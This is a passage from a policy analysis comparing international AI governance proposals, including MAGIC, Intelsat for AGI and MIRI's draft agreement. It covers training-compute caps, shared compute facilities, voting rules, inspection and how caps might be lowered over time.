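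OpenAI's leaders have suggested a similar step-by-step rule without a monopoly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to superintelligence and require safeguards before each increase. No developer would need an exemption, but several companies would approach each limit at once, under the competitive pressure that MAGIC would remove.

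Forethought justifies its threshold mainly by the benefits of having one developer, so its plan does not depend on the claim that nobody can train safely above 10²⁷ FLOP. But Forethought does have to show that a single project would be careful enough. For this, the draft treaty relies on a responsible scaling policy, in which a developer commits to particular safeguards as its models become more capable. Miotti rejects such policies because they let development continue until tests reveal a danger, and would instead require developers to show safety before continuing. A country that accepted MAGIC's reply to the objection would therefore have little reason to be satisfied with Intelsat for AGI.

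### The power of a single developer

Even a monopoly that controlled its models perfectly could fall into the hands of one government. Belfield acknowledges that his partnership could reduce the number of Western frontier developers from perhaps four to one, although he points out that rising costs are already concentrating AI in a few companies. Forethought considers dictatorship one of the main risks of AGI, and designed much of its plan to stop the United States from taking over the project:

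- Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.
- Leaders of all founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.
- Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.
- The models could not be loyal to any one country or person.

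Decrypting a stored model would require six of nine keys. Five governments together would not have enough, so the United States could not steal the model by seizing its own part. But a model has to be decrypted while it is running, unless special hardware protects it. The American government could surround a data centre on its own territory and copy the weights from running machines. It could also disconnect the shutdown switch first. The other founders' best protection might be that half of the chips would be outside the United States.

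The draft treaty also omits some of the strongest safeguards. It requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, but not the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, and it does not mention the switches or the divided weights. The voting shares therefore matter more than they first appear to.

Companies could own shares but not vote. If the project counted only voting shares, and companies bought at least 22% of the total, the American 52% would become two-thirds of the votes, enough for the United States to make every major decision alone. If the project counted all shares, the nine founders together would have 67%, barely enough for a major decision, so a single founder's absence could block one. Adding the founders' agreement to the treaty would stop the United States from deciding alone, but an absent founder could still block a decision.

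Another weakness is that Forethought lets the project change the threshold and approve outside training runs without counting either as a major decision. The American government could therefore use its simple majority to let a favoured American company train above 10²⁷ FLOP while refusing a Japanese one. MAGIC has a related conflict of interest, because Miotti would let it set the limit on everyone else's training. The Canadian think tank's convention could avoid this conflict by giving political decisions, scientific advice, monitoring and research to separate bodies.

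*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) includes safeguards against theft of the weights and power grabs from within, since voting rules do not protect a project from its own staff. The project's board would limit the authority of AI systems that do research, with more human oversight as they speed up the work. An international board would need these protections even more than a company's board does, because its members might live in nine capitals and see only what the contractor showed them.

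The forum proposal gives countries outside the project's leadership more power to stop it. About 30% of the members could vote to switch off computing sites. The sites would be far from cities so that a country with strong enough armed forces could attack them as a last resort. The low voting threshold makes it harder for a majority to hide an abuse of power, but it also lets a minority shut down services that other countries depend on. The military option would protect only countries strong enough to use it, and an attack could start a war between nuclear powers.

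## Shared compute that stays within a training cap

A developer exempt from the training cap is powerful because nobody else may train above it. A shared facility could avoid creating such a powerful developer by obeying the cap itself. It could still supply chips for everything that remained legal, such as smaller training runs, modifying existing models and running them for the public.

A facility can have three relations to a cap:

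- **Silent.** Its design does not mention a cap. The EU's AI Factories, the Centre for Future Generations' developer, the blueprint for bridge powers and the UN's fund are all silent.
- **Exempt.** It may train above a cap that binds everyone else, like MAGIC or Intelsat for AGI.
- **Bound.** It keeps to the same limit as everyone else and supplies compute for permitted work.

If the EU joined a treaty that capped training compute, its AI Factories would have to comply even if their own rules set no cap. But EuroHPC awards machine time in node-hours, not FLOP, so someone would have to start adding up the FLOP for a model that a research group had trained partly in Finland and partly in Italy.

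Nobody appears to have published a full design for a shared compute facility bound by a training cap. The closest texts are a footnote, two short treaty proposals and one long draft agreement, all by people who want a cap.

### The compute bank, a treaty and an open letter

In a footnote to their proposal for MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues write that some versions of the plan would include a "compute bank", "a centralized resource of computing power that can be accessed remotely". Its staff would mainly monitor how much compute people used and for what. Users would presumably have to stay below 10²⁴ FLOP, like everyone outside MAGIC, but the footnote does not settle this. It also gives no size, price or eligibility rules. The most likely users are the outside safety researchers mentioned in the same footnote, who would study how models work internally and try to prove limits on their behaviour.

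*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes the same cap but does not name an exempt developer. The draft treaty would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. Countries would negotiate in good faith to create an international agency that would enforce the treaty and research how to control very powerful AI. The agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. The draft does not specify whether the agency itself could train above the limit to get that evidence, which would make it an exempt developer.

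Miotti's article on sharing commits countries to work towards measures so that "potential benefits from safe and beneficial artificial intelligence systems are distributed globally", but it does not entitle anyone to chips or models.

The ban also covers possession and use, which makes it much wider than a limit on training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a public facility could not run it. Smaller models would come under the regulations. Suppose the Malawian team's model, which has 8 billion weights, had been trained on 15 trillion tokens. That training would have taken 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and the team would have to show that it followed suitable safeguards before using the model to answer farmers' questions.

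The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* was published on 31 October 2023, the day before the UK's AI Safety Summit. It proposes a cap on training compute and a "CERN for AI Safety", a joint laboratory for "pooling resources, expertise, and knowledge in the service of AI safety". The cap would apply to "any given AI model", which taken literally includes the laboratory's own models. This is the clearest example of a cap that binds a shared institution, but the letter sets no number for the cap and does not offer outsiders time on the laboratory's machines. Other countries would instead get access to safe models over a network, to give them less reason to join a race.

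In the press release *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (Content Engine, 2023), Yoshua Bengio, a supporter of the letter, wants companies to show that their systems are safe beyond some level of computing power. A company that could do so would be free to continue, so this would not be a fixed limit.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

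*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes in far more detail what people could do below a cap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, published this draft in November 2025. The United States and China would lead, and either could veto decisions by the agreement's technical body.

| Activity | Rule |
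|---|---|
| New training run below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| New training run from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it |
| New training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from special exceptions |
| Further training of a model that already exists | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |
| Running a model that already exists | Allowed under monitoring |

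The allowance for existing models is generous. With 10²³ FLOP, a research group could train a model with 70 billion weights on about 240 billion more tokens, compared with the one billion tokens the Malawian team had.

MIRI's draft would also bring many owners' chips into the same buildings. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger data centre, but would still own them and could use them remotely. Governments could also buy chips. A public compute pool could begin with those purchases, in a building that inspectors already monitored.

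MIRI's promises of access are vague by comparison. It lists "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use" among the benefits that could persuade countries to join. It also suggests "pooled resource mechanisms" to spare countries the cost of independent AI programmes, but only in an appendix about how governments might build up to the agreement. The agreement's articles let members own and buy chips under supervision, much like Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, but they do not give a country without chips the right to use anyone else's.

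MIRI's exceptions above 10²⁴ FLOP are for activities such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety evaluations. A bound facility could host these runs if the technical body approved them. The exceptions are narrower than MAGIC's exemption because they apply to a particular use, whoever does the training. However, a very large medical model might also learn general skills, and inspectors would have to detect this during training.

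### How much a large machine could do under a cap

The 200,000-superchip machine in the Centre for Future Generations' €31.5 billion plan is a useful test case. Assume that each superchip performs 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, twice the earlier figure for a single B200, and that training uses 40% of this speed:

200,000 × (5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 = 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second

The machine would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes.

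| Limit per run | Time on the whole machine | Time on one campus of 40,000 superchips | Superchips needed to finish in 30 days | Possible runs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 25 seconds | 2 minutes | 2 | 1.26 million |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 42 minutes | 3.5 hours | 193 | 12,600 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 29 days | 145 days | 193,000 | 12 |

MIRI assumes that developers use 8-bit numbers, which these chips process twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and reach 50% of the theoretical speed. Under these assumptions, the machine would hit the lower cap even sooner, in 17 minutes.

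A cap on each training run therefore still allows a very large facility. Over a year the machine could perform 1.26 × 10²⁸ FLOP, as much as 18 of the Colossus runs, and all of it would be legal if no single run exceeded the cap. The operator would run about a thousand projects at once. If 100 countries had equal shares, each would have 2,000 superchips, enough for ten month-long runs at the cap at any one time. An equal share of the €1 billion UN fund would be 23 superchips.

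Countries might not need a machine this big. If a thousand research groups each did five training runs a year at the 10²⁴ limit, they would use only 40% of the machine's capacity. But the operator could use the remaining chips to run existing models. At the rate estimated earlier for OpenAI, the whole machine could serve more than a billion people.

The low cap also removes most of the financial argument for developing a model jointly. Ten countries that split the €890,000 cost of a run at 10²⁴ FLOP would each save only about €800,000. A shared machine would still reduce the number of sites inspectors have to watch and offer countries something in return for giving up frontier training.

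#### Separate campuses and slow connections

At a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the Centre for Future Generations' campuses would not need very fast links between them. A month-long run at the cap needs 193 superchips, which fit into six of Nvidia's standard racks. Those racks need fast connections to each other, but not to the rest of the building or to other countries. Governments could therefore spread the machine across as many as fifty countries without slowing the largest legal run.

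Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, finishing the largest permitted run in 90 days would take about 64,000 superchips, more than one campus would have. The campuses would then need fast links between them, and the operator would have to interrupt other projects for the largest runs.

Slow connections would also make cheating harder. A government that seized the whole machine could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP within an hour and complete a run 35 times that size in a day, which is more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-4. MIRI would give a country up to 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspicious site, which is far too long for a facility this powerful. MIRI therefore wants continuous monitoring at declared sites, and would let the technical body restrict the bandwidth between chips.

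The operator could divide the building into blocks of six racks with only slow links between them. To train a much larger model, someone would have to rewire the building in front of the inspectors or use a training method that works over slow connections. MIRI would restrict research into such methods for this reason. But the blocks would not enforce the cap on their own, since a user could exceed it by training on one block for longer.

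### What counts as one run

The figure of 12,600 runs a year depends on what counts as a run. Researchers often train many versions of a model with different settings and keep the best one. MIRI's definition of a training run includes large searches of this kind. If a group tried 100 versions, together they might have to stay below 10²⁴ FLOP, an average of 10²² each. This rule is sensible, since the failed versions help to produce the successful one, but it would give researchers much less freedom than the figure of 12,600 suggests.

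Other cases are harder to count. MIRI limits each round of further training to 10²³ FLOP but does not explain how to treat ten successive rounds on the same model. A group could train a thousand models separately, each just below the cap, and combine them into one system that sends each question to the most suitable model. Inspectors might catch this, because MIRI would allow only approved techniques in runs above 10²² FLOP. But they would have to know about the plan to combine the models, and each run might look harmless on its own.

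What a training cap covers also depends on how it defines a FLOP. Miotti counts only operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now train mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Taken literally, this definition would exclude most of the work in a modern training run. MIRI avoids this problem by counting the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

The facility would also need enough inspectors to approve the runs. If users filled the machine with runs just under 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would have to assess about 35 a day. If one American and one Chinese inspector needed a week to review the code and data for each run, and worked 44 weeks a year, the facility would need almost 300 such pairs. MIRI's technical body could shorten the queue by presuming that certain kinds of work, such as medical research, were acceptable. Without such shortcuts, the number of inspectors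 would limit the facility long before the number of chips did.

### Lowering the cap

Like MAGIC's cap, MIRI's would have to fall as training became more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, the rate MIRI cites, the cap would drop from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 3.7 × 10²² after three.

The best model that users could legally train would stay about equally capable but become much cheaper to train. After three years, a run at the cap would need only seven superchips for a month and cost about €33,000. The machine could complete 340,000 such runs a year. Almost any university could afford to rent seven superchips elsewhere, so the facility would have to attract users with other things, such as good data, technical support or quick approval.

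Lowering the cap would disrupt research that takes several years. The Belgian group's run of 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP would be legal under the original cap and illegal a year later. The group might have published its results by then, but nobody could legally repeat the experiment at full size.

Enforcement outside the facility would get harder too. The most that anyone could keep without monitoring is 16 H100s, which MIRI estimates would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Three years later, the same chips could reach the lower cap then in force in 27 days. An invention could cause the same problem without warning. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about as much progress as two ordinary years.

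Miotti would have countries review the limit at least once a year. MIRI would let the head of the technical body change it immediately, but keeping the change beyond 30 days would require approval from both the United States and China. MIRI's approach protects better against a sudden invention, but a researcher could lose permission for a training run halfway through.

### Which research could continue

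MIRI also wants to slow this progress by restricting research into better training methods. This could restrict a shared laboratory more than the cap would. MIRI wants to prevent methods that greatly reduce the compute needed for general-purpose AI, but Contucci and colleagues' centre would look for them. The European Future AI Initiative's work on new designs could also conflict with MIRI's restrictions, as could the neglected approaches that the Centre for Future Generations wants to fund.

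Scientists who use AI for a particular purpose would be much less affected. MIRI would encourage work on drug discovery, materials, medical diagnosis and climate models. CERN's model of particle collisions should qualify, as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities. Mathematicians could keep using existing language models, although OpenAI could also keep using any unreleased model it had already trained.

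A facility bound by the cap would therefore suit chemists and doctors better than researchers who want to invent new kinds of AI. It could also serve safety researchers, who can study the inner workings of an existing model without training a new one. In that role it would resemble the open letter's joint safety laboratory, but would also offer computing time to outsiders.

Miotti's treaty has no comparable ban on research into training methods. A laboratory bound by the treaty could look for more efficient methods, but each one it found would give governments a reason to lower the cap further.

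### Clauses for the designs that do not mention a cap

A design that is silent about a cap would need new clauses before the facility could operate under one:

1. **A purpose that it can achieve below the cap.** The Centre for Future Generations wants to turn promising methods into large general-purpose models, and the blueprint for bridge powers includes a few projects to train the largest ones. Both would have to drop these aims or postpone them until governments lifted the cap.
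2. **A definition of one run.** It would have to cover number formats, repeated attempts, further training and systems that combine several models.
3. **A record for each model.** The record would follow the model between machines, including those outside the facility.
4. **A FLOP limit in every award of machine time.** Applicants to EuroHPC already estimate their node-hours, so converting these into FLOP would be easy. The operator would also need the right to stop a job automatically when it reached its limit.
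5. **The same rules for every tenant.** The EU will buy only part of the computing time in its gigafactories. Commercial customers would have to obey the cap too, and cloud companies that resold capacity would have to pass the rules on to their own customers.
6. **Inspection with protection for users.** MIRI would require a developer to submit all its training code and data before a run above 10²² FLOP, and would share information about the run with the American and Chinese governments. Scientists who distrust OpenAI with their unpublished ideas might not like this any better.
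7. **Compensation when the cap falls.** The EU plans to buy gigafactory time over five years. Its contracts should settle whether users can finish runs already under way, and who pays for time that they can no longer use.
8. **A guaranteed share for countries that accept the cap.** The UN's fund would choose recipients by need and ask for no promise about training. If governments want compute to be a reward for accepting a limit, they have to specify how much each country gets and what would make it lose its share.
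9. **A plan for members that leave.** Under MIRI's draft, a country that withdrew would have to give up its large clusters or disable them during a 12-month notice period. If the shared machine was on its territory, the other members would need the right to remove their chips.

The UN's network would need to change the least. Most of its users would adapt existing models on small amounts of borrowed compute, so it could accept a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and lose almost no projects. The Centre for Future Generations' developer would lose much more, because without income from new large models it would have to depend on grants, specialised models and rent.
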